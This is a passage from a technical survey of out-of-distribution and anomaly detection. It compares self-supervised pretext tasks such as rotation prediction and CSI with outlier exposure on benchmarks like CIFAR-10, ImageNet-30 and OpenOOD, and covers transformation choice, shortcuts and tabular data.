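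Rotation is a harmful augmentation in ordinary contrastive learning. When Tack and colleagues added it to the random augmentations, the network learned to give upright and rotated images similar features, and average AUROC on one-class CIFAR-10 fell from 87.9% to 76.5%. When they instead treated rotated copies as negatives and added a rotation classifier, AUROC rose to 94.3%.

### The CSI score

The score combines three measurements of each turned copy of the new image: its similarity to the nearest familiar training image turned by the same angle, the length of its feature vector, and the rotation classifier's logit for the correct angle. In the formula, S is one of the four rotations and x_m is a training image:

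$$s(x) = \sum_{S}\left[\max_m \text{sim}\big(z(S(x)),z(S(x_m))\big)\cdot\frac{\|z(S(x))\|}{\bar n_S} + \frac{\ell_S(S(x))}{\bar \ell_S}\right]$$

The logit for the correct angle is ℓ_S, and the bars mark averages over the familiar training images at that angle. A high value means a familiar image, so negating the value gives an OOD score.

Suppose that at each of the four angles, a horse has a nearest similarity of 0.9, a vector of average length and an average logit. Each angle contributes 0.9 × 1 + 1 = 1.9, and the total is 7.6. If a car has a nearest similarity of 0.6, a vector 60% as long as average and half the average logit, each angle contributes 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.86, and the total is 3.4.

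Surprisingly, length helps even though the contrastive loss depends only on the directions of the vectors. Tack and colleagues suspect that lengthening the vectors is an easy way for the network to align two views, since the same difference between two vectors makes a smaller angle when both are long. On one-class CIFAR-10, similarity alone had an AUROC of 90.1%, length alone 92.7%, and their product 93.3%.

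### What CSI adds to rotation prediction

The table gives AUROC for detectors that use the same type of network. In the last two rows, all classes in the dataset count as familiar, but the network gets no labels.

| Test | Rotation prediction | Rotation and shift prediction | CSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-class CIFAR-10 | 88.4% | 89.8% | 94.3% |
| One-class CIFAR-100, 20 groups | 77.7% | 79.8% | 89.6% |
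| One-class ImageNet-30 | 65.3% | 77.9% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10 without labels, CIFAR-100 as outliers | 79.0% | 82.3% | 89.2% |
| ImageNet-30 without labels, Places365 as outliers | 52.6% | 53.1% | 78.3% |

CSI does better throughout, and it partly fixes the failure on scenes. Most of its advantage seems to come from better features. A network trained only to classify rotations reached 88.6% on one-class CIFAR-10. When Tack and colleagues trained the network with the full CSI loss but still scored images only by the rotation classifier, it reached 93.8%. Adding the contrastive part of the score raised this by half a point.

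Some pairs of classes are harder to separate than average, and the difficulty depends on which class the detector was trained on. A CSI detector trained on cats had an AUROC of 67.0% on dogs, while one trained on dogs had 90.3% on cats. Similarly, a detector trained on deer had 69.0% on horses, while one trained on horses had 94.2% on deer.

CSI also has a version for labelled classes, in which two views match if they share both the class and the rotation, so the ten classes of CIFAR-10 become 40. An ordinary classifier then trains on the resulting features, and the detector uses the classifier's MSP. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 and AUROC with CIFAR-100 as the outliers.

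| Training | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 93.0% | 85.8% |
| Contrastive learning with class labels | 93.8% | 88.6% |
| CSI with class labels | 94.8% | 90.5% |
| The same, averaging the predictions over four rotations | 96.1% | 92.2% |

More than half of the improvement from 85.8% to 90.5% came from contrastive learning with labels, and the rest came from the rotations. On house numbers, adding rotations lowered AUROC from 97.3% to 96.5%, but AUROC rose to 97.9% when the detector averaged over all four angles.

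### Training and test costs

Training CSI takes a lot of computation. The version without labels trains for 1,000 epochs with eight views of every familiar image per epoch, so each image passes through the network 8,000 times. The labelled version trains for 700 epochs, followed by 100 for the final classifier. Golan and El-Yaniv's method trains for three epochs on 72 versions of each image, which makes 216 passes. The original CIFAR schedule for outlier exposure makes about 110 passes per familiar image, plus passes for the outliers during the last ten epochs. The networks differ in size, so these counts are only a rough guide to computing time.

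At test time, the full CSI score needs 40 forward passes per image because it uses ten random views at each of the four angles. Using one view per angle cuts this to four passes but lowers AUROC on one-class CIFAR-10 from 94.1% to 92.2%. The labelled version needs one pass, or four if it averages over the rotations.

Searching for the nearest training image also takes time and memory, but clustering the training features can reduce both with little loss. Tack and colleagues compared new images only with the cluster centres. When the number of centres was 1% of the number of training images (50 per angle for a CIFAR-10 class), AUROC fell by 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 points on ImageNet-30.

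## Choosing the transformations for a pretext task

A transformation is useful for detection if the network can recognise it on familiar data and recognising it depends on features that unfamiliar inputs lack. If the network can't recognise the transformation even on familiar data, familiar inputs score as badly as outliers. Outliers score as well as familiar inputs when the network can recognise the transformation from features that both share.

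Mirroring fails the first condition when the familiar digit is an 8. In Golan and El-Yaniv's digit experiments, a network trained to tell 8s from mirrored 8s had an AUROC of 64.6% with 3s as the outliers. When the network was trained to tell 8s from 8s shifted by seven pixels, AUROC rose to 91.9%.

The second condition is harder to judge in advance. The detector worked well, even though the position of the ink might seem enough for a network to recognise a shifted 3 as easily as a shifted 8. Slightly less confident answers on the 3s may have been enough.

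Golan and El-Yaniv also tried blurring, sharpening and gamma correction, which changes the brightness of the midtones, but all three made detection worse. They suspect that these transformations can destroy important features of the image, whereas flips, shifts and rotations mostly preserve them.

### Data with no natural orientation

Suppose the familiar images show an object that looks the same after every quarter turn, such as a plain round plate seen from above. The four rotated copies are identical, so the network can do no better than assign each rotation a probability of 0.25, which gives a rotation score of ln 4 = 1.39. Training does not push the network's outputs to be different for other images. If it outputs 0.25 for every rotation of every image, a car also scores 1.39 and the AUROC is 50%.

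The individual images don't have to be symmetrical for this to happen. A photograph of a harbour taken from directly overhead changes when someone turns it, but the turned photograph could just as well have been in the dataset. The same is true of cells on a microscope slide and of many textures. In the formula for the ideal rotation output, all four densities are then equal, which again gives 0.25 for each angle. (A network can still memorise the orientation of its training images, so low training loss does not rule this problem out.)

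Some data has only part of this symmetry. A playing card looks the same after a half turn, so the best output is 0.5 for each of two angles, and the score is ln 2 = 0.69. The network could solve the task if the only rotations were 0 and 90 degrees.

A builder can also create the problem by accident, because many training programs randomly mirror or rotate images to add variety. If the program does this before applying the pretext transformation, mirrored or rotated images become part of the familiar data, and the network can't distinguish them from the images the pretext task altered.

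### Comparing transformations in CSI

Tack and colleagues compared rotation with five other transformations on one-class CIFAR-10. Cutout blanks out a patch, a Sobel filter keeps mainly the edges, and shuffling cuts the image into equal parts and rearranges them. The other two are added noise and blurring.

They first trained an ordinary contrastive network and measured how well it separated images altered by each transformation from unaltered ones. They call this the transformation's "OOD-ness". They then trained with each transformation in turn, using the altered copies either as further views of the same image or as negatives. The detector's AUROC was 87.9% without any of the six transformations.

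| Transformation | OOD-ness | AUROC, copies as views of the same image | AUROC, copies as negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 85.2% | 76.5% | 94.3% |
| Shuffled parts | 83.8% | 73.1% | 90.7% |
| Cutout | 79.5% | 84.3% | 88.5% |
| Blur | 76.0% | 88.0% | 89.2% |
| Noise | 74.4% | 85.5% | 89.3% |
| Sobel filter | 69.2% | 85.0% | 88.3% |

All six transformations helped as negatives, but only rotation and shuffling helped by more than 1.4 points. OOD-ness is a convenient guide because a builder can measure it with familiar images alone. The two transformations with the highest OOD-ness also worked best here, although cutout ranked above blur and noise, which worked slightly better.

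A builder shouldn't choose transformations by OOD-ness alone, however. Replacing every photograph with static would give a very high OOD-ness but teach the network little about the familiar class. Tack and colleagues therefore look for altered images that are clearly unfamiliar but still meaningful.

The best choice also depends on the data. When Tack and colleagues used textures as the familiar data and photographs of textiles as the outliers, rotation made CSI worse than ordinary contrastive learning. A rotated texture is still an ordinary texture, so the loss pushed apart images that belonged together. Adding noise changes a texture, and CSI with noise did better than ordinary contrastive learning.

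### Combining transformations on ImageNet-30

With larger photographs, a single pretext task may not be enough. Hendrycks and colleagues added several components to their rotation predictor for one-class ImageNet-30:

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Rotation | 65.3% |
| Rotation and shifts | 77.9% |
| Rotation, shifts and self-attention | 84.8% |
| Rotation, shifts, self-attention and resizing | 85.7% |

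In the last row, the network also predicts whether the program has resized the image, a task added because these photographs are larger than CIFAR-10's.

The gains from shifts and self-attention overlap. Adding shifts raised AUROC by 12.6 points without self-attention but by only 3.2 points with it, because rotation and self-attention already reached 81.6%. Replacing the original network with a different architecture raised the AUROC of plain rotation prediction from 65.3% to 77.5%, almost as much as adding shifts did without self-attention. Comparing transformations therefore means little unless the networks are the same.

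### The choice as a hidden hyperparameter

Measuring which added transformations raise AUROC requires outliers, which someone building a detector usually doesn't have. A researcher who compares transformations on the test outliers and reports the best one has used information that should not be available. Yoo, Zhao and Akoglu (2022) argue in *Data Augmentation is a Hyperparameter* that this practice has made self-supervised detection look more successful than it is.

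They tested 13 transformations with three kinds of detector:

- A denoising autoencoder learns to restore the original image from an altered copy, and its reconstruction error is the OOD score.
- DeepSAD moves the features of familiar images towards a centre and those of altered copies away from it.
- A transformation predictor works like Golan and El-Yaniv's detector.

The study covers 420 tasks. In 360 of them, one class of a dataset is familiar and another is the outlier. In the other 60, the researchers made the anomalies by erasing a patch, flipping the image upside down or inverting its colours, so they could train a detector with the exact change it would later have to find. The table shows the transformation predictor's AUROC on CIFAR-10.

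| Transformation in training | Erased patch | Flipped image | Inverted colours | Unknown class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erased patch | 79.7% | 50.3% | 50.8% | 50.5% |
| Flip | 63.9% | 95.9% | 83.6% | 78.0% |
| Inverted colours | 64.5% | 71.7% | 99.4% | 75.3% |
| Rotations, flips and shifts | 76.0% | 94.4% | 88.1% | 86.3% |

Predictors detected each type of artificial anomaly best when trained on the matching transformation. A predictor trained to recognise erased patches detected no other type of anomaly better than chance.

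A poor match can be worse than using no transformation. When the anomalies were erased patches, nine of the 13 transformations made the denoising autoencoder significantly worse than an ordinary autoencoder, and only the three that alter a small part of the image made it better. The size of the training patches also mattered. The anomalous patches averaged 19% of the image's width. Training with patches up to 40% of the width helped, but training with patches of 60% or more made the results worse.

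An improvement in the average can also hide losses on particular outliers. With airplanes as the familiar class, adding rotated airplanes improved DeepSAD overall, especially on birds, frogs and deer, but made it worse at detecting cars and trucks, which it had detected easily without the rotated copies. Yoo and colleagues attribute this to the backgrounds. Photographs of cars and trucks usually show the ground, which already sets them apart from airplanes, whereas the rotated airplanes trained the detector to reject unusual images of the sky.

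In images of house numbers, a 6 turned upside down looks like a 9, so rotated 6s are excellent training examples for a detector that has to recognize 9s as outliers. With 6 as the familiar digit and 9 as the outlier, the ordinary autoencoder had an AUROC of 54.9%, and the one trained with rotations had 90.3%.

Predicting rotation works less well, by contrast, for detecting manufacturing defects. A scratched screw has the same upright orientation as an intact one, so a network can recognise its rotation just as well. Yoo and colleagues cite earlier work in which rotation averaged an AUROC of 73.1% on industrial defects, compared with 90.9% for a task that cuts out a small patch and pastes it elsewhere in the image. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022), a survey, also finds that transformation classifiers do poorly on MVTec-AD, the dataset of manufactured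 goods.

The criticism is weaker for detecting unknown classes in upright photographs. Across the 360 class-against-class tasks, rotations and flips improved both the autoencoder and DeepSAD more than any other transformation, so someone building a detector has reason to choose them before seeing any outliers. Golan and El-Yaniv also acknowledged that their transformation set is a hyperparameter, and they used the same 72 transformations for all four of their main datasets. The artificial anomalies are also an extreme case, since real outliers are rarely exact copies of a training transformation.

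Yoo and colleagues make a similar complaint about outlier exposure, because researchers used different outlier collections for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This seems less serious, since researchers can match the size and style of the familiar images without knowing the test outliers. In one-class tests, though, the test outliers come from the same dataset as the familiar class, so a collection that matches the familiar images also matches the test outliers.

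### Tuning without labelled anomalies

One way to avoid choosing by hand is to tune the transformation on unlabelled data that contains some anomalies. In *DSV*, Yoo et al. proposed a loss that compares trained detectors without labels, but it requires training a separate detector for every candidate setting. Yoo, Zhao and Akoglu (2025), in *End-to-End Augmentation Hyperparameter Tuning for Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, instead adjust the transformation while the detector trains. Their method, ST-SSAD, repeats four steps:

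1. The program alters the familiar training images with the current settings, such as a patch size or an angle of rotation.
2. The detector takes a training step to distinguish the altered images from the unaltered ones.
3. The program computes feature vectors for the familiar images, the altered images and the unlabelled images, then rescales all of them together to a fixed overall spread.
4. It changes the settings to reduce a validation loss, which measures how well the familiar and altered images together match the unlabelled ones.

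For n unlabelled images with rescaled feature vectors z, the validation loss is

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{z}\big(\|z-\mu_{\text{familiar}}\|+\|z-\mu_{\text{altered}}\|\big)$$

where each μ is the average vector of its group.

Suppose the features lie on a line. The familiar training images are at 0, and two unlabelled images are at 0 and 3, the one at 3 being an anomaly. If the altered images are at 2, the loss after rescaling is 1.15. If a larger patch moves them to 3, where the anomaly is, the loss falls to 1. The program can therefore find a better setting without a label identifying the anomaly.

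Step 4 needs a gradient, which an abruptly erased patch does not provide. ST-SSAD therefore uses a darkened patch with soft edges, whose size, shape and angle can change gradually. For rotation, it tunes the angle. It starts from four different settings and keeps the one that spreads the OOD scores on the unlabelled data most widely.

The 2025 paper tests 18 pairs of house-number digits and 23 kinds of defect in cables, carpets, grids and tiles. ST-SSAD was the best method on 16 of the digit pairs. Its AUROC averaged 80.6% over all 18, compared with 71.4% for choosing a new random angle in every epoch. On the defects, it was best on nine of the 23 and averaged 72.2%, compared with 68.4% for random patches of the same kind, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

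Results vary widely between defects. AUROC was 97.4% for grey strokes on tiles but 7.6% for metal contamination on carpets, where the detector scored the normal image as more anomalous in nearly every pair of normal and defective images. Oil stains on tiles were also difficult. They are brighter than the tile, and the patch can only darken it, so no setting of the patch can imitate them.

ST-SSAD therefore solves only part of the problem. It tunes the size of a patch or the angle of a rotation, but the researchers still used knowledge of the anomalies to choose patches for the defects and rotation for the digits. The method also needs unlabelled data that contains anomalies, and if later anomalies differ from these, the tuning may not suit them. Deforce, Lee and colleagues, in *TSA on AutoPilot*, apply self-tuning to time series, where an anomaly may be a spike, a sudden break or a change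 of trend.

### Shortcuts

A network may recognise a transformation by the traces it leaves instead of by the image's content. If a program shifts an image to the right and fills the gap with black pixels, the black strip reveals the shift. The network can then solve the task on any image, familiar or not, so the second condition fails. Filling the gap with reflected pixels, as Golan and El-Yaniv did, makes the trace less obvious but doesn't necessarily remove it.

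Quarter turns are safer because a square image still fills its frame and every pixel keeps its value. Turning an image by 30 degrees leaves empty corners and blends neighbouring pixels, which slightly blurs the image. Resizing also blends pixels, so a network trained to recognise resized images may learn to measure sharpness.

Even with quarter turns, the photographs themselves can contain shortcuts. If a camera prints the date in the bottom right corner, the network could predict the rotation of any photograph from that camera by using the position of the date instead of the object. Cropping out the date, or covering it in every image before rotating, removes this clue.

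### Pretext tasks for tables

Rows of a table have no orientation, so they need other transformations. Bergman and Hoshen (2020), in *Classification-Based Anomaly Detection for General Data*, use random affine transformations, which multiply each record by a matrix and add a vector:

$$T_m(x) = W_m x + b_m$$

GOAD applies several transformations to each record and trains a network to place the results of each transformation in a separate cluster. One transformation might replace two columns with their sum and difference, which turns the record (2, 1) into (3, 1). At test time, GOAD applies all the transformations to a new record, and the record looks less familiar when the network assigns the results to the wrong clusters.

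Later work changed this design. *Self-supervise, Refine, Repeat* (2021) found that an ordinary classifier gave similar results without the clusters, but it still varied the number of transformations between datasets. *Neural Transformation Learning for Deep Anomaly Detection Beyond Images* (2021) had the network learn the transformations and needed only 11, far fewer than GOAD.

Random transformations may suit tables poorly. *SORTAD* (2023) points out that the columns of a table, unlike the pixels of an image, need not have an underlying relation. It also warns that anomalies can make a transformation easier to recognise and so look more familiar than ordinary records.

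In two comparisons on tabular data, pretext tasks did worse than the k-nearest-neighbours method (k-NN), which flags a record if it is far from the closest training records and needs no neural network. *Anomaly Detection Requires Better Representations* (Reiss et al., 2022) found that k-NN on the original columns did better than GOAD and a contrastive method across 31 datasets. *Understanding the limitations of self-supervised learning for tabular anomaly detection* (Mai, Davies and Griffin, 2023) tested nine pretext tasks, including recognising rotations, shuffled columns and replaced values, on 26 datasets. For all nine tasks, k-NN did worse on the features the network had learned than on the original data.

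One example of this problem is a dataset of more than 500,000 network connections, including 2,211 attacks, with each connection described by three numbers. On the original numbers, the simple detectors had a median AUROC of 99.7%. On the features from rotation prediction, k-NN fell to 71.8%, while a classifier trained with labelled attacks still reached 99%. The features therefore still contained the information needed to distinguish attacks from normal connections, but the distances between connections no longer reflected it.

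Mai and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant directions that the network adds when it turns three numbers into more than a hundred. Suppose an attack differs from a normal record by 3 in one useful direction, and any two records differ by 1 in each of 100 irrelevant directions. Two normal records are then 10 apart, and the attack is 10.4 from a normal record, so distance barely distinguishes the attack. In line with this explanation, detection improved when they removed the 10% of directions in which the normal data varied most.

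Pretext tasks did help with some artificial anomalies. Contrastive tasks beat k-NN run on the original data when anomalies differed only slightly from a nearby group of normal records. Predicting rotations or replaced values worked better when each value was normal but the combination was not, as with a six-year-old who has a mortgage. For anomalies scattered widely across the data's range, no pretext task improved on using the original data. Someone building a detector for tabular data should therefore try k-NN first and add a pretext task only for a kind of anomaly that k-NN misses.

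### Tests before relying on a pretext task

The following tests check the two conditions and look for the failures described above. Most need no outliers from the real application.

1. Measure how often the network recognises each transformation on familiar data that it did not see in training. If accuracy on the four rotations is near 25%, the task is useless. If the network only confuses two of the transformations, dropping one of them may be enough.
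2. Run the pretext task on images of random noise. A quarter turn or a shift leaves no clue in pure noise except traces of the processing, so accuracy clearly above chance points to a shortcut.
3. Alter familiar images in ways that will occur in use, such as blur, poor light or a tilted camera, and check the false-alarm rate. Deng, Gould and Zheng (2021), in *What Does Rotation Prediction Tell Us about Classifier Accuracy*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 classes and rotations together and tested it on 500 altered versions of the data. Rotation accuracy and classification accuracy fell together, with a correlation of 0.977. This is useful for noticing that a classifier has become unreliable, but it also means that a rotation score can flag familiar classes just because conditions have changed.
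4. Compare the detector with the same method trained without the transformation, where one exists, and with k-NN. Report the results for each kind of outlier separately, because an average would have hidden the losses on cars and trucks in Yoo and colleagues' airplane example.
5. Choose the transformations before looking at the final test outliers. If the choice needs example outliers, use different kinds for the choice and for the final test.

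## Experiments that compare the two signals directly

Most of the results so far come from papers that tested one signal at a time, each with its own networks and test sets. Researchers have also compared the two directly, in both the one-class and the labelled setting, by training both kinds of detector on the same familiar data and testing them on the same outliers. The results depend heavily on where the outliers come from.

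### The 2019 one-class comparison

In their 2019 paper on self-supervision, Hendrycks and colleagues trained a separate detector on each CIFAR-10 class and used the other nine classes as test outliers. For the pretext detector, they used their version that predicts rotations and shifts. The outlier exposure detector was a binary classifier trained to distinguish the familiar class from web photographs in 80 Million Tiny Images, excluding images that also appear in the CIFAR datasets. Both detectors used the same network architecture.

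The binary classifier used the focal loss, which gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies well. If p is the probability the network gives to the correct answer, the loss is

$$-(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p$$

With γ = 0, this is the ordinary classification loss. With γ = 2, an example with p = 0.9 has a loss of 0.001 instead of 0.11, and one with p = 0.5 has a loss of 0.17 instead of 0.69. The harder example's loss is then about 160 times the easier one's, compared with about seven times under the ordinary loss. The purpose was to make the classifier learn from difficult examples.

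The pretext detector averaged an AUROC of 90.1%, compared with 87.3% for outlier exposure, and did better on eight of the ten classes. With deer as the familiar class, it reached 92.7%, compared with 81.7% for outlier exposure. With airplanes, outlier exposure did better, reaching 87.6% compared with 77.5%. A plane in the sky can point in almost any direction, so its rotation is probably harder to predict than a deer's.

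The overall result depended on the choice of pretext task. A detector that predicted only rotations averaged 83.3%, four points below outlier exposure. Golan and El-Yaniv's method averaged 82.3% in this comparison, although they had reported 86.0%. That 3.7-point gap is larger than the 2.8-point difference between the two signals.

On one-class ImageNet-30, the pretext detector seemed to outperform outlier exposure by a much larger margin. Outlier exposure, trained with photographs from ImageNet-22K that excluded the ImageNet-1K classes, had an average AUROC of 56.1%. The best pretext detector had 85.7%, and even rotation prediction without the added components reached 65.3%. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that a self-supervised detector can surpass a fully supervised one.

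However, 56.1% is suspiciously low. Liznerski and colleagues got 61.1% on the same benchmark with Deep SVDD, which uses no outliers. A large collection of varied photographs should have made detection easier.

### The reruns

Ruff and colleagues repeated the outlier exposure experiments with the same familiar data and outlier collections, using ten training runs per class. Liznerski and colleagues later added CSI, the contrastive method that uses rotated copies, to the comparison. The table gives average AUROC.

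| Detector | Training outliers | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation and shift prediction, best 2019 version | No | 90.1% | 85.7% |
| CSI | No | 94.3% | 91.6% |
| Binary classifier with focal loss, 2019 | Yes | 87.3% | 56.1% |
| Binary classifier with focal loss, rerun | Yes | 95.8% | 97.5% |
| Binary classifier with ordinary loss, rerun | Yes | 96.1% | 97.7% |
| Hypersphere classifier, rerun | Yes | 95.9% | 97.3% |

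The reruns reversed the 2019 result. On ImageNet-30, the same loss with the same outlier collection scored 41 points higher than before. On CIFAR-10, outlier exposure now beat the 2019 pretext detector on every class:

| Familiar class | Pretext tasks, 2019 | Outlier exposure, 2019 | Outlier exposure, rerun with the same loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 77.5% | 87.6% | 95.9% |
| Car | 96.9% | 93.9% | 98.7% |
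| Bird | 87.3% | 78.6% | 92.3% |
| Cat | 80.9% | 79.9% | 88.8% |
| Deer | 92.7% | 81.7% | 96.6% |
| Dog | 90.2% | 85.6% | 94.1% |
| Frog | 90.9% | 93.3% | 97.8% |
| Horse | 96.5% | 87.9% | 97.6% |
| Ship | 95.2% | 92.6% | 98.0% |
| Truck | 93.3% | 92.1% | 97.5% |

Chance is an unlikely explanation for differences this large. For airplanes, the rerun's results had a standard deviation of only 0.11 points.

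Ruff and colleagues could not explain the old ImageNet-30 result, because its code was not public. Changing the focal loss's γ made little difference, so the loss itself was probably not the problem. They suggest that the 2019 training batches may have been unbalanced, whereas theirs always held 128 familiar images and 128 outliers. An ImageNet class has only about 1,300 training images. Most batches drawn at random from these and millions of outliers would contain no familiar image, and the network would learn very little about the familiar class.

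Unbalanced batches may not be the whole explanation, though. The imbalance would have been even greater on CIFAR-10, with 5,000 familiar images and nearly 80 million outliers, but outlier exposure still reached 87.3% there.

Data augmentation also affects the results. The 2019 detectors were trained on randomly cropped and mirrored images, and the rerun added random colour changes and pixel noise. When Ruff and colleagues trained the hypersphere classifier on CIFAR-10 without any of these alterations, its AUROC fell from 96.1% to 91.8%, a drop that is also larger than the original gap between the two signals. A bigger network can't explain the improvement on CIFAR-10, because the rerun used a small one with three convolutional layers.

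The reruns' tables contain a labelling mistake. Liznerski and colleagues list 85.7% on ImageNet-30 as the result of a pretext detector that also trained on outliers. In the original table, this detector used no outliers. The mistake doesn't affect the conclusion, since the rerun scored 12 points higher, but it means that this figure is not evidence about combining the two signals. (The 2019 paper does report a combined detector for CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 95.6%.)

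CSI is the strongest pretext method in this comparison. The plain binary classifier put 3.9% of pairs in the wrong order on CIFAR-10, compared with 5.7% for CSI. On ImageNet-30, the classifier got 2.3% wrong and CSI got 8.4% wrong. The CSI results come from Tack and colleagues' experiments, which used different networks, so the small difference on CIFAR-10 is less certain than the larger one on ImageNet-30.

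### Outliers from the same source

These one-class tests suit outlier exposure unusually well because the training outliers came from the same collection as the familiar images and the test outliers. Zhang and colleagues point out that both CIFAR datasets are subsets of 80 Million Tiny Images, so all three sets of images in the CIFAR-10 experiments came from that collection. In the ImageNet-30 experiments, all three came from ImageNet.

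When the training outliers come from the same source as the in-distribution images, the network can't rely on easy cues such as image quality and framing. What it learns instead carries over easily to test outliers of the same size and style. Someone with photographs from one factory or one microscope will rarely find outliers that match so well.

The training outliers may also have included some of the test classes, although Ruff and colleagues state that they did not. For CIFAR-10, the researchers had removed only the CIFAR images, not other photographs of the same classes. For ImageNet-30, they removed whole classes, which is much safer, but ImageNet-22K may still contain classes closely related to the test classes.

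Overlapping classes probably explain little of the result, however. A few hundred random outliers were enough on ImageNet-30, and most of these must have come from unrelated classes. A detector trained with only beavers as outliers also worked fairly well for cars.

Liznerski and colleagues tested outlier exposure on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing, using CIFAR-100 photographs converted to greyscale as training outliers. The detectors trained with outliers had AUROCs between 86.4% and 87.7%, only slightly above the 86.3% of Deep SVDD, which used none. Golan and El-Yaniv's detector, which used 72 transformations, had reached 93.5% on the same kind of test.

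This comparison has limits. The networks differed, and the training outliers may have failed because they were too easy, whatever their source, since a greyscale photograph of a fish is very easy to tell from a picture of a shirt. Either way, if a builder can't find outliers that resemble the familiar data in form, outlier exposure may lose the advantage it showed in the reruns, and a pretext task may work better.

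### The labelled comparison in OpenOOD v1.5

*OpenOOD v1.5* compares the signals in the labelled setting. Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, with three training runs per method. They kept the classes of the training outliers separate from those of the test outliers. For the CIFAR datasets, they started with the 800 ImageNet-1K classes that are not in Tiny ImageNet and used WordNet, a database of word meanings, to remove 203 classes related to CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The training outliers were shrunken photographs from the other 597 classes. For ImageNet-200, they used the 800 ImageNet-1K classes that are not in ImageNet-200.

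For each CIFAR classifier, the near-OOD images came from the other CIFAR dataset and Tiny ImageNet. The far-OOD images were handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. ImageNet-200 had two near-OOD sets, SSB-hard (49,000 images from 980 other ImageNet classes) and NINCO (5,879 hand-selected images). Its far-OOD sets were plants and animals from iNaturalist, textures, and varied web photographs from OpenImage-O.

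The table combines the results that Zhang and colleagues report for AUROC and for classification accuracy.

| Familiar data | Measure | Ordinary classifier, MSP | Rotation prediction | CSI | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near-OOD AUROC | 88.0% | 92.7% | 89.5% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far-OOD AUROC | 90.7% | 96.6% | 92.0% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 95.1% | 95.4% | 91.2% | 94.6% |
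| CIFAR-100 | Near-OOD AUROC | 80.3% | 76.4% | 71.5% | 88.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far-OOD AUROC | 77.8% | 88.4% | 66.3% | 81.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Accuracy | 77.3% | 76.0% | 61.6% | 76.8% |
| ImageNet-200 | Near-OOD AUROC | 83.3% | 81.6% | Not tested | 84.8% |
| ImageNet-200 | Far-OOD AUROC | 90.1% | 92.6% | Not tested | 89.0% |
| ImageNet-200 | Accuracy | 86.4% | 86.4% | Not tested | 85.8% |

On all three datasets, outlier exposure has the best near-OOD result in the table and rotation prediction has the best far-OOD result. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, rotation prediction is also worse than the ordinary classifier at near-OOD detection. When the familiar data covers many kinds of object, the network probably learns to recognise the upright position of objects in general, including unfamiliar ones, but digits and textures lack the same clues.

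A builder who expects both near-OOD and far-OOD inputs can estimate which method would do better overall from the share of each. AUROC is an average over OOD inputs, so its value for a mixture is the weighted average of the values for the two groups. If n is the share of OOD inputs that are near-OOD, the AUROC on CIFAR-100 is 88.3n + 81.4(1 − n) for outlier exposure and 76.4n + 88.4(1 − n) for rotation prediction. The two are equal when n is about 37%, and outlier exposure is better above that share. The break-even share is 22% for CIFAR-10 and 52% for ImageNet-200.

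CSI does much worse here than in the one-class tests. Its classifier was only 61.6% accurate on CIFAR-100, almost 16 points below the ordinary classifier. On CIFAR-10 it was 91.2% accurate, compared with 94.8% in Tack and colleagues' own experiment. These results may therefore reflect a bad training run more than a weakness of contrastive learning. Still, the method was hard to reproduce at full strength on a new dataset, which is a practical problem. Zhang and colleagues could not run it on ImageNet with the computers they had.

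The full ImageNet-1K has no outlier exposure result because suitable training outliers that didn't overlap with the test sets were hard to find. Rotation prediction, which needs no outliers, raised far-OOD AUROC from 85.2% to 90.0% and near-OOD AUROC from 76.0% to 76.5%. But ASH reached 95.7% on far-OOD and 78.2% on near-OOD without changing the trained classifier. It discards most of the classifier's internal activations before computing a score. A comparison of training signals should include such methods, since someone building a detector may not need to retrain the network.

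### Results for each test set

Near-OOD results differ greatly between test sets, which the averages don't show. *OpenOOD v1.5* has two near-OOD test sets for each dataset, and *RankOOD* (2026), which proposes a detector trained on the order of class scores, lists the results for each set separately. The table gives AUROC.

| Familiar data | Test outliers | Ordinary classifier, MSP | Outlier exposure |
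|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 87.2% | 90.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 88.9% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Handwritten digits | 92.6% | 90.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 91.5% | 99.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Scenes | 88.9% | 96.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 78.5% | 76.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 82.1% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Handwritten digits | 76.1% | 80.7% |
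| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 78.4% | 84.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Textures | 77.3% | 82.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Scenes | 79.2% | 78.4% |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard | 80.4% | 82.3% |
| ImageNet-200 | NINCO | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| ImageNet-200 | Plants and animals | 92.8% | 90.3% |
| ImageNet-200 | Textures | 88.4% | 87.8% |
| ImageNet-200 | Web photographs | 89.2% | 89.0% |

On CIFAR-100, the near-OOD gain of eight points comes entirely from Tiny ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 images, outlier exposure did slightly worse than the ordinary classifier. Outlier exposure also lowered the OOD-based FPR95 from 50.7% to 0.2% for Tiny ImageNet but raised it from 58.9% to 61.3% for CIFAR-10. The near-OOD rate of 30.7% that Wan and colleagues give for outlier exposure on CIFAR-100 matches the average of 0.2% and 61.3%, so it describes neither kind of outlier well.

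The likely reason is that Tiny ImageNet and the training outliers both consist of shrunken ImageNet photographs, whereas both CIFAR datasets come from 80 Million Tiny Images. Although the classes don't overlap, a network can detect Tiny ImageNet from traces of its source, which don't help it tell CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. Zhang and colleagues also attribute the high average to the similarity between the training outliers and Tiny ImageNet, and conclude that training outliers help mainly when the test outliers resemble them.

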